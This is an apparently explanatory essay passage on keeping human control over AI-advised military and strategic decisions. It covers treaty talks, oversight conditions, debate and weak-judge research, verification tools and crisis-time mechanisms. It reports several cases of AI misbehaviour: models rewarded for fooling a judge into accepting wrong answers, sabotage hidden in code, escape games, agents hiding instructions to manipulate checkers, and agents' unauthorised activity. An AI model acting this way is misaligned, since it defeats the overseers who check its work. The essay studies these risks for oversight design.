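The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons uses a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. E-International Relations (2022) cites a Congressional Research Service report which found that the wording is deliberately flexible, so what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the context. At the time, the department had no explicit ban on AI systems making decisions to use force. A flexible standard is easier to apply to a long decision process than a rule about pulling a trigger. But a leader who signed an AI's plan after two minutes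 could call her judgment appropriate, and nobody could show from the phrase alone that she was wrong.

Countries have discussed common rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty covering weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgment. It also reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes, and that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

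The cuts matter whether or not one supports the treaty that Human Rights Watch campaigns for. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, had argued in August that these requirements helped to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. An outsider would also need traceability and explainability to check whether anyone had real control.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention works by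 consensus.

Even a binding version of the experts' text would probably not cover an AI that only gives advice. The text describes weapons and other components that can together identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". If an officer has to approve each target, the software that suggests it seems to fall outside this description. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) makes this distinction for Lavender and The Gospel, systems the Israeli army has used to help identify alleged targets in Gaza. It also warns that operators may come to approve such recommendations automatically.

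It is not always clear which software counts as part of a weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, whereas the final text covers components "operating together" and depends on what they are capable of. Software that analyses sensor data might therefore count because it could supply data to a weapon. An AI that advises on whether to cut a data centre's electricity would still not count, since no weapon is involved. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a separate UN forum where countries have begun to discuss wider military uses of AI, but a government might not treat a power cut as a military matter.

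### Options that disappear before anyone signs

Weapons rules concentrate on the use of force, which usually happens at a particular place and time. E-International Relations argues that people should instead treat a military decision as the output of a process, because AI used anywhere in the process can change the result. Army and Marine planners already identify in advance the "decision points" when a commander will probably have to choose, and list the courses of action for each one. An AI could control the agenda by writing that list. An AI that tracks events could also influence the choice by reporting, or failing to report, that a decision point has arrived.

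In the 12-hour example, the AI detects the opening and finishes its analysis by the third hour, and the leader must decide by the eighth. Suppose that in the second hour the advisor forecasts that the rival would break any deal, and leaves bargaining off its list of options. Staff then send the available engineers to the power station, so nobody is free to set up a secure channel to the rival. The leader signs the order in the eighth hour. She understands it, could refuse it, and accepts responsibility for it. The decision would appear to be under full human control if it were tested only at that moment, even though she had lost the chance to bargain six hours earlier.

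An officer who doubts a target can usually hold fire, but a leader who refuses to act when time is short may let the more dangerous AI system win. She also can't limit the effects of strategic advice the way a commander can limit a weapon to one area for one hour. She can limit the action she takes, for example by cutting electricity to a single site for six hours, but acting on the advice might still determine which system holds power for years.

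### Four conditions for strategic advice

A standard that covers the whole process has to be based on what people can do at each stage. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control in these terms, requiring that identifiable people be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also be accountable if they fail to use this ability when they should.

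The paper lists three questions for every organisation that builds or uses advanced AI: who inside it can refuse, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. To answer adequately, an organisation must name a person, give a date and a number that others can measure, and either describe a way to stop that someone has used or tested or admit that nobody has done so.

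Nobody has tested this proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues support it with theories of governance and fifty older practices, from football refereeing to bank supervision, but accept that none of the theories proves it will succeed. Three of the researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions. Still, their definition fits well with the conditions from the weapons debate, and the definition and conditions together suggest a test for AI-advised decisions.

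| Condition | What would satisfy it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | A named person has stopped the advisor, in earnest or in an observed drill | A rule that someone must sign |
| Comprehension | The leader can give the plan's aim, its main assumptions and the options it left out | She found the advisor's explanation convincing |
| Independent checks | People with their own information have checked the claims that matter most | A second AI agreed, using the same data |
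| Time to intervene | A drill shows that people can stop the action before it becomes irreversible | An off-switch exists |

Authority is easier to grant than to use. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They also warn that people who face too much personal blame choose whatever is easiest to defend. If reviewers would blame a leader for overruling her AI advisor but not for following it, she may never dare to use her authority.

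A decision-maker can understand an AI's advice without knowing how the model works. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats users' "functional understanding" as a key part of meaningful human control over weapons. For advice, the equivalent is knowing what the plan depends on and what would make it fail, such as the existence of a second power supply.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe NASA's independent checks on software whose failure could kill astronauts. A separate team does the checking, with its own managers and budget. A government that bought a second AI from another company to check the first would get some technical independence, though less than it might expect, because models often share errors. If the officials who chose the first advisor also ran the second, the check would have no managerial independence.

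The last condition has its own time limit. Suppose an AI has begun closing network routes and the effects become irreversible after two hours. If staff need 60 minutes to notice a mistake, the leader needs 30 to decide and the operators need 20 to stop the machines, they finish with ten minutes to spare. If noticing takes 75 minutes, they are five minutes too late. Noticing the mistake can easily be the slowest step. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May 2026, but nobody grasped its wider significance until July.

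### The strike on a school in Minab

During the 2026 war against Iran, a deadly strike on a school in Minab drew attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. In September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses had told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The article links this warning to Military Times' earlier coverage of the strike.

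Kahn and colleagues' account of Maven gives good reason to think that AI affected the campaign as a whole. But it doesn't establish that an AI proposed the school as a target, that an officer relied on a wrong AI description of it, or that people working more slowly would have spared it. Neither does the witnesses' warning, which is a judgment about AI-enabled decisions in general. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes more generally that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

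The four conditions help identify what an investigation would need to find out. Suppose, for illustration, that people compiled a target list that still described the building as military, and nobody checked it. The independent check would have been missing, whether or not AI played any part. Now suppose that an AI ranked the building highly and an officer approved it within seconds. The officer would have had the authority to refuse, but not the understanding or time to use it.

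AI can also contribute without making a mistake. If a person chose the target, but AI had sped up the campaign so much that officers had only moments for each target, they could have lost control just because they had too little time. Investigators could distinguish these cases by establishing who listed the building, when anyone last checked its use, what the approving officer saw, how long he had to decide, and how late someone could still have called off the attack.

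Legal responsibility stays with people in all three cases. The laws of war require warring parties to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. According to Prompt Media, the UN holds that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

Targeting is still a limited guide to strategic decisions that must be made quickly, because a government choosing between two AI systems faces one enormous decision instead of thousands of similar ones. But if an advisor revised its plan every few minutes, staff could be just as short of time, because they would still be checking one version when the next arrived.

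### Can a test allow speed without approving a formality?

A sceptic could object that no version of this test is useful, because a leader who follows a strict version will act too late and a loose version will approve any plan that someone has signed. Even people who want much more human control take the problem of delay seriously. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that armed forces should keep more humans making decisions and slow the spread of digital systems that displace human skill, but it accepts that they must risk highly automated systems where speed is critical.

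How much the test slows a decision depends on the time available. In the 72-hour example, the AI's work takes seven hours, which leaves people 65 hours to check the plan and decide, so even a strict test causes no significant delay. In the 12-hour example, they have five hours. The government can do some of the work before any crisis by naming who may refuse, setting out its aims and rehearsing the stop. People can then spend the five hours checking the two or three claims on which the plan depends. The leader may still not understand the plan well enough to pass the test. She might be right to act anyway, but she would be delegating part of the decision, and the official record should show that she knew it.

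If the window is seven hours or less, no person can decide once it has opened. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that letting a system act faster than people can respond is a decision to give away control, and that two people should make that decision together in advance or it should not be made. The test then applies to that earlier decision. The paper's rules for AI agents that run on standing instructions suit this case. Each agent must have a named owner, a stated purpose, no more permissions than the purpose requires, and an expiry date. A government that had authorised an automatic power cut would therefore have to renew the authority regularly, which would make someone reconsider it.

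It is hard to tell from the number of refusals whether a leader's approval is a formality. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. Exercises could measure judgment more directly. Suppose a leader reviews 20 sound plans and 20 with a serious hidden flaw. If she rejects 15 of the flawed plans and two of the sound ones, her approval is evidence that a plan is sound. If she rejects two of each, her approval is a formality, and if she rejects 15 of each, she refuses often but isn't telling good plans from bad. The exercise can include only flaws that its designers have thought of, so a good score would be weak evidence that she could spot a plan that fails in a new way.

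## Would AI tools limited to narrow jobs or to checking avoid the problem?

A leader who can't assess an AI's whole plan in five hours could instead use AI tools only for separate, narrow jobs, such as estimating how long a hospital's fuel will last, or for checking claims that are easier to confirm than to discover. People would choose the questions and the actions, without recommendations from the tools. If this worked, step 4 of the delegation trap would fail, because people could act in time without handing over the whole analysis.

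The proposal relies on answers being easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm that they do takes a few seconds. Someone who could never have found the answer can still reject a wrong one, so she doesn't have to trust whoever supplied it.

A *verification-only aid*, which checks claims or plans but does not propose or carry out action, would not save enough time in the earlier 72-hour example. People would still have to produce the plan, and their analysis alone takes 96 hours. Narrow tools could save more. Suppose 72 of those 96 hours are spent on bounded questions that tools can answer in two hours and staff can check in six. If other tools handle detection and execution, the total falls to 61 hours, including a full day for the leader's decision, which is within the 72-hour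 limit. But people would still have 24 hours of analysis to do, twice what the 12-hour window allows. For a window that short, they would have to do most of the work in advance.

### Tasks that come with a check

Formal proofs have the widest gap between the difficulty of finding an answer and the difficulty of checking it. A formal proof is written in a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a program checks the steps one at a time. An AI can search for the proof by any method and for any length of time. If it makes a mistake, the proof fails at the step that breaks a rule. People need to trust only the checking program, which can be short enough for experts to examine line by line.

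Mathematical proofs can also help keep a tool limited to its job. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which comes with a proof that it isolates programs from one another. Each program can use only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission for. Autonomous systems that relied on seL4 withstood a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A government could use similar software to let a tool read electricity meters but not send orders to a power station.

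A proof shows only that something fits its formal description. If the description of a secure network leaves out a maintenance cable, the network can be insecure even though the proof is valid. Nobody knows how to formally describe a rival that will keep its promises.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a rule that covers more than mathematics, under which a task may be delegated only if there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the person or system delegating the task keeps splitting it into smaller ones until each matches an available check, such as a proof or a software test. For example, a government planning a power cut could split the work into listing the site's supply lines, calculating how long nearby hospitals can run on generators, and drafting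 orders to the operators, and engineers could check each result.

A plan can be unsound even if each of its parts is correct. The hospital's fuel might come from a depot that depends on one of the lines the government intends to cut, and nobody would learn this from any of the three tasks. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people can also deliberately hide a harmful project by splitting it into tasks that look harmless, so that its purpose appears only when someone combines the results. Someone therefore has to check the whole plan as well as its parts, which takes longer.

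### Debate before a human judge

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so the honest side has an advantage even if the judge knows much less than either debater.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that a judge may need to check remarkably little. One system, Alice, carries out a long calculation made up of simple logical steps and writes down the result of each. The other, Bob, either accepts the calculation or points to a step that he claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation has *s* steps, the judge never has to read more than

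log₂(*s*) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. The logarithm covers the bits that identify Bob's step, and the other three are the step's two inputs and its output. For a calculation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits.

The proof covers formally defined problems. It assumes that Bob can find any mistake that matters and that the judge never checks a step incorrectly. Arguments about a rival's intentions can seldom be broken down into steps that settle the question when checked. For example, a debate about whether a rival will honour a deal might come down to the claim that it has honoured similar deals before. The judge could confirm this and still not know whether the rival will honour this one.

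Hurried people also make mistakes when they check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for this by stating its guarantees using two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If both rates are 10 per cent, and every mistake by the person lets the claim through, about 19 per cent of false claims will pass. More time would help reduce the second rate but not the first, which depends on how good the check is.

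### How well do weaker judges assess stronger systems?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess and estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability. A chess player with that disadvantage can expect to win about one game in eleven.

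| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates are also optimistic in one way, because they allow for a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next, and Engels and colleagues chose the number of links that gave the best result. They made the estimates by fitting straight lines to the models' scores and extending those lines.

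These games are simple, and the models are well over a year old. The models were also told to deceive or escape, and a system with its own reasons for doing so might behave differently. The trends may be more useful than the percentages. In the main debate test, more capable models made better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling judges. In the code game, capability helped the saboteurs more than the overseers. The stronger saboteurs were no better at hiding their work, but they wrote more sabotage that worked. A government choosing jobs for a checking tool would therefore need to test each job separately.

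Newer research has used people as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single AI that had to argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

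Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while questioning a single AI left it about the same (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). Each debater had three turns of about 100 words, so most people could read a debate in two or three minutes. That would suit a leader in a hurry, but 57.6 per cent is not far above guessing. Combining several people's answers by a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Discussion among those people after the debate added nothing. A leader with five hours might therefore have several officials read the same debate and record their answers separately.

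AI judges were less dependable. Debate helped GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this could be chance, and a small Google model's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit to people doesn't carry over reliably to weaker AI judges, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to save time by automating the judge too.

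*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. A stronger model solved coding or logic problems, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was right, with or without comments from a critic. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution, so neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it would not have chosen. Critics helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking when they had the critic's comments.

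Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits what happens when people take an advisor's word for something. One critique did as well as a longer exchange, so a short procedure may be enough. Before a crisis, a government could test whether its AI critic finds faults that its officials miss, and whether the officials then confirm them.

Judges also have weaknesses that a system can learn to exploit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic also competed for the judge's approval, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But in early trials with no limit on length, the critic won almost every time by writing more,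 because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer, which made them somewhat less clear. An advisor trained on officials' approval could learn to exploit their weaknesses in the same way, and in most crises nobody would have a known correct answer to check its advice against.

### Predictors and separate services

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that is *non-agentic*, meaning it does not pursue goals of its own in the world. It could help researchers and act as a guardrail on AI agents. A government might ask it how likely a hospital blackout would be if the power went off at noon, then decide for itself whether to accept that risk.

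If developers can build such a system, it would answer the worry that an advisor might use its analysis to pursue its own aims, but it would do less to reduce dependence. If staff write three plans and ask the system for each one's chance of success, it is only predicting. If they instead have software generate 1,000 plans, score each with the same system and show the leader the highest-scoring one, she receives a recommendation, even though neither program has aims of its own. Whether people still make the choice therefore depends on how they use the predictor as well as on how developers built it.

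K. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services divides the work among many AI systems. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes each system as a service that delivers a specialised result with limited time and resources. Together, the services could do almost everything people do, including creating new services, without anyone building a single superintelligent agent. In a crisis, one service could translate intercepted messages, another could map electricity lines, and a third could forecast repair times.

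Someone still has to combine the results from separate AI services. People could do this if they had enough time, but under a deadline they would be tempted to add an AI coordinator, which would then decide which services to consult and what to pass on. The essay mentions a "Virtual Lab" at Stanford in which one agent coordinates several specialised scientific tools. This is a sensible way to do research, but in a government the coordinator would have much the same influence as the advisor that the separate services were supposed to replace.

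### Which parts of a strategic decision can people check?

"Has this data centre shut down?" is a good question for an AI tool, because people can check the answer by reading the meters and visiting the site, without knowing how the tool reached it. A rival might tamper with the meters or run the site on a generator, but an inspector would have a good chance of noticing.

People have no way to confirm an AI's answer to "Should we side with system A?" Under the rule that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a government would split that question into smaller ones, many with answers that people could confirm.

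| Question | What people could check before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Has system A lost this data centre? | Meter readings and a visit |
| Does system A have a copy running elsewhere? | Finding one proves that it does, but finding none doesn't prove that it doesn't |
| Would the power cut affect a hospital? | Supply maps and a call to the hospital's engineers |
| Does the plan stay within the limits the leader wrote down? | The plan and the limits, side by side |
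| What would system A do if it won? | Its past conduct, which is weak evidence |
| How much harm is acceptable to stop system B? | Nothing, because this is a value judgment |

People can keep the last question for themselves without losing anything, since the proposal is meant to leave such judgments to them. The question of what system A would do is harder. It has a factual answer, and an AI might predict it better than any official. But the leader can't confirm the prediction until she has acted, and by then system A may be too powerful to stop. Splitting the question further doesn't help much. She could check whether A has kept its promises so far, but a system that expected to gain decisive power might keep every promise until it had that power.

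Narrow tools could therefore give her a much better picture of what each system has and what a power cut would do, in time to use it. To choose between the systems, she would have to rely on her own forecast or on one she couldn't check. She might do better to look for an action that depended less on that forecast, such as a reversible cut.

### How a checker can steer people

A tool that checks plans but never proposes any can still influence the decision by rejecting them. Suppose staff submit ten plans, and the tool wrongly finds fault with all four that involve negotiation. The leader will probably cut the power, although the tool has recommended nothing. The tool also examines only the plans people give it, so it can't assess bargaining if nobody thinks of it.

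Staff can limit this influence by requiring every rejection to name a specific fault they can confirm, such as a second supply line at a stated address. They would then catch a false objection quickly. Approval is harder to test, because failing to find a fault doesn't show that there isn't one. A checker that shares the blind spots of whoever wrote the plan will approve the mistakes that result from them.

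How much an approval is worth also depends on how many of the plans are sound to begin with. Suppose a checker passes 90 per cent of sound plans and 20 per cent of flawed ones. If half the plans it sees are sound, a plan that passes has an 82 per cent chance of being sound. If tired staff in an unfamiliar crisis produce nine flawed plans for every sound one, the chance falls to 33 per cent. The leader should trust an approval less in the second case, even though the tool works equally well in both.

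She needs evidence that the tool works at all, but AI tools give their users few signs of failure. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) compares them with MRI scanners. Radiologists know that a patient who stops holding their breath will spoil some scans, so they can pause when that happens. An AI's wrong answer usually looks like a right one, and the AI's confidence score may be high for both. The paper recommends giving users better information about when a system is likely to fail and deciding carefully which parts of the work to give to the AI and which to people.

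A good record is not enough reason to trust a tool either. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an AI agent could build a strong reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. They also warn that an agent could hide instructions in its work to manipulate the AI that checks it. Practice plans with hidden flaws could test both the leader's judgment and the tool.

Checking takes time, though people can share the work. If six claims in a plan each take an hour to confirm, a single team needs six hours and misses the five-hour limit in the 12-hour example. Three teams working in parallel need two hours, which leaves the leader three hours. But people who receive too many requests may start to approve them by habit. Tomašev and colleagues would let routine work through and require more effort from people when a task is critical or the AI is uncertain. The uncertainty test would miss an AI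 that was confidently wrong, so a person should check the claims on which an irreversible action depends, however confident the tool is.

Competition can reward those who skip checks, which makes all these limits harder to keep. Tomašev and colleagues propose compulsory checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions. A regulator could enforce these checks among companies in one country, but nobody could enforce them on a rival government or on an AI system outside anyone's control.

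Even without pressure from a competitor, staff may widen a checking tool's role. When the tool finds a fault in a plan, someone will ask it for a fix. That fix might be better than anything the staff could write in the time left, and next time they may ask for one before writing their own. After a few crises, the tool would be drafting most of the plans. Officials could watch for this by recording every request for a fix and how often the tool's wording reaches the final order.

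## Can AI be used to give people more time?

Officials are most likely to let a tool meant for checking plans draft them instead when they are short of time. AI could give them more time without rushing the leader's decision. People can act before an opening closes by seeing it coming, doing most of the analysis beforehand, or making it last longer. A government can improve its own warning and preparation without anyone's permission. Making the opening last longer is harder because it usually means slowing a rival down.

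### Seeing an opening before it arrives

If a government learns on Monday that a rival will depend on a single data centre from Friday, it has four extra days to plan its response. *Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a forecasting tool that could give this kind of warning. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and the tool turns it into several precise ones. "Is the rival becoming vulnerable?" might become "Will one site supply more than 80 per cent of its computing power at any point this month?" The tool then looks for similar past cases and current evidence, and estimates a probability for each question.

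Early versions of AI forecasters already exist. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* mentions a competition for AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, and notes that bots can update their forecasts around the clock, while human forecasters have other things to do. Forethought considers current systems comparable to strong human forecasters. It adds that they often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything they have seen, and that past cases help least with some of the most important questions. Questions about a contest between AI systems too powerful for people to defeat would be among these.

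Forethought also proposes automating open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information such as financial disclosures and past behaviour. A user could click on a report that a company had bought 40 generators and see several possible explanations, with the evidence for each. But the most useful facts are often secret, and organisations that knew about such tools would choose more carefully what to reveal.

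Even a good warning system would mostly give false alarms if openings were rare. Suppose one opening occurs every 200 weeks, and the system flags 90 per cent of openings a week ahead but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet weeks. Only about 8 per cent of its warnings would then be real. That is enough to justify getting a plan out and updating it, which takes a few days of staff time two or three times a year, but nowhere near enough for cutting off a rival's power.

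### Doing the analysis beforehand

Many people whose job is to think about the future already use AI for the early stages of their work. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) describes a survey in which 60 to 69 per cent of participants used AI for tasks such as scanning for new developments and summarising data. The participants thought AI was incapable of true judgment.

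Forethought would go further and automate scenario planning, which now takes workshops and a lot of expert time. The user describes a situation and a possible action. AI models play the main actors, and another model acts as game master and decides what happens when their choices conflict. The software runs the scenario hundreds of times, then reports how often each outcome occurred and where a small change would have altered the result.

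Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and any bias in the game master would affect every run. The models playing the leaders could also bias the results. The ones in Payne's nuclear crisis games never chose to concede anything, so a simulator built on them might never show a bargain succeeding. Forethought suggests testing the method on history, using models whose training data stops before a past crisis, to see whether the scenarios would have provided any useful information about what came next.

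Tests like these take weeks, which is the main reason to do them in a calm period. In the 12-hour example, the AI analyses the situation after the window opens. The table compares that with a case where staff have already written a plan for this kind of crisis and only have to update it. AI still detects the opening and carries out the order. The figures are again invented.

| Step | AI analyses the crisis (hours) | Staff update their own plan (hours) |
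|---|---:|---:|
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| Analysis | 2 | 3 |
| Execution | 4 | 4 |
| Left for the leader's decision | 5 | 4 |

In this case, preparation leaves the leader with four hours instead of five, but she is much better off. She spends them on a plan that her own staff wrote and that she has rehearsed, rather than one she is seeing for the first time. If the crisis resembles none of the prepared scenarios, she is back to relying on the AI.

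### Why faster trading gave nobody more time

A government that prepares well may still have less and less time to decide, because its rivals are getting faster too. The same thing has happened in financial markets. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Both follow the S&P 500 share index, so their prices should move together. When one price jumps, the other lags briefly, and a fast enough trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one for an almost certain profit.

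These opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds by 2011. Competition had made traders faster, but the profit on a typical opportunity hardly changed over the same period. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Budish and colleagues blame exchanges' practice of processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose ten equally fast firms see the Chicago price jump. One has an outdated offer posted in New York and tries to withdraw it, while the other nine try to accept it. The withdrawal arrives first only one time in ten. Another firm therefore usually profits from the outdated price even though all ten are equally fast, and every firm has a reason to become faster.

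They propose *frequent batch auctions* instead. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then process them all together at a single price. A trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster than a competitor would benefit only if news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond before the auction, which is one-thousandth of the interval. If several traders noticed the same outdated offer, they would have to outbid one another for it, which would correct the price and leave little profit from being first.

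The tenth of a second between batch auctions is too short for a person to think, but some contests could have much longer intervals. Two governments could exchange sealed offers once a day and open them together, so an AI would gain nothing by replying within a second. Either government could still attack between rounds. Batch auctions avoid this problem because a trade on an exchange happens only when the exchange processes it.

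### How well do trading halts work?

Exchanges can also halt trading temporarily. During the 2010 Flash Crash, the Chicago exchange's software automatically paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds. The US market regulators' report on the crash found that prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Five seconds is long enough for selling programs to stop reacting to each other's orders, but hardly long enough for people to work out what is happening.

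The pause covered only the futures, so individual shares kept trading elsewhere. More than 300 securities had some trades at prices over 60 per cent away from their prices moments earlier. Regulators then introduced pauses that stopped trading in an individual share on every US exchange at once.

A halt can also cause the panic it was meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when a major share index moved 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The index hit both limits on the first day. Three days later, it hit both within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended the rule. Investors who feared being unable to sell probably tried to get out before the market closed, which pushed prices towards the limit.

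The US version did better in March 2020, when falls of 7 per cent set off 15-minute pauses on four days and the market never reached the next limit, at 13 per cent, on any of them. An industry working group later concluded that the pauses had worked as intended and found little sign of a rush to sell beforehand, although its members included the exchanges that operate the rule. The wider spacing of the US limits probably helped. After the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to end trading for the day in China, while in the US it took six points to trigger another short pause.

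An agreement to halt AI development at some level of capability could cause a similar rush, since each side would want to be as far ahead as possible when everyone stopped. A series of short, limited pauses would give them less reason to rush than a single pause that might last for years.

### Slowing a rival with or without its consent

An agreed pause gives people time only if they would detect cheating before the cheater gains a decisive lead. Suppose gaining that lead takes 30 days of secret training. If inspectors visit once a month, the other side may find out too late. If AI monitors electricity use and flags the site after two days, and people take five more to confirm the cheating, the other side has 23 days left to respond. This monitoring doesn't require AI to recommend anything, but it works only at known sites.

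Governments won't readily let a rival watch their data centres. *design sketches for a more sensible world*, an overview of the series that includes Forethought's forecasting tools, describes possible "privacy-preserving assurance tech" that would help people trust agreements. One candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a government could use one to show that no training run had exceeded an agreed size, and still keep its companies' work private. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists such proofs among several privacy techniques and says that many of them are still much costlier and harder to use than ordinary methods.

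The essay also proposes AI *fiduciaries*, which would look for deals that benefit both sides, negotiate the terms and help enforce them. It cites work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's code. If each program can confirm how the other will respond, the two may be able to cooperate where uncertainty would otherwise stop them. Governments are a long way from this because the leading AI systems are neural networks, and nobody can reliably predict what a neural network will do by inspecting the numbers inside it. A fiduciary could still save days by drafting terms and finding the points on which two governments already agree, though its users would need to see the offers it turned down.

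A government can lengthen some windows without the rival's agreement. In the data centre example, the window closes when the rival finds replacement capacity. That would take longer if cloud companies had already agreed not to rent large amounts of computing power to customers they couldn't identify. AI could help those companies spot one customer hiding behind many accounts. Stronger defences have a similar effect in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, because they increase the time an attacker needs.

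### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun setting up a shared arrangement that could give their leaders more time. Their presidents agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* At talks in New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips.

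The White House announced the result after a summit in Washington later that week. Its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), promises a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The fact sheet gives no starting date. It also doesn't define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and nobody has clarified what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The two governments were still setting up the channel on 10 November, when Bessent described it in a speech in New York, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

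In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, both governments must first require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger for using it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

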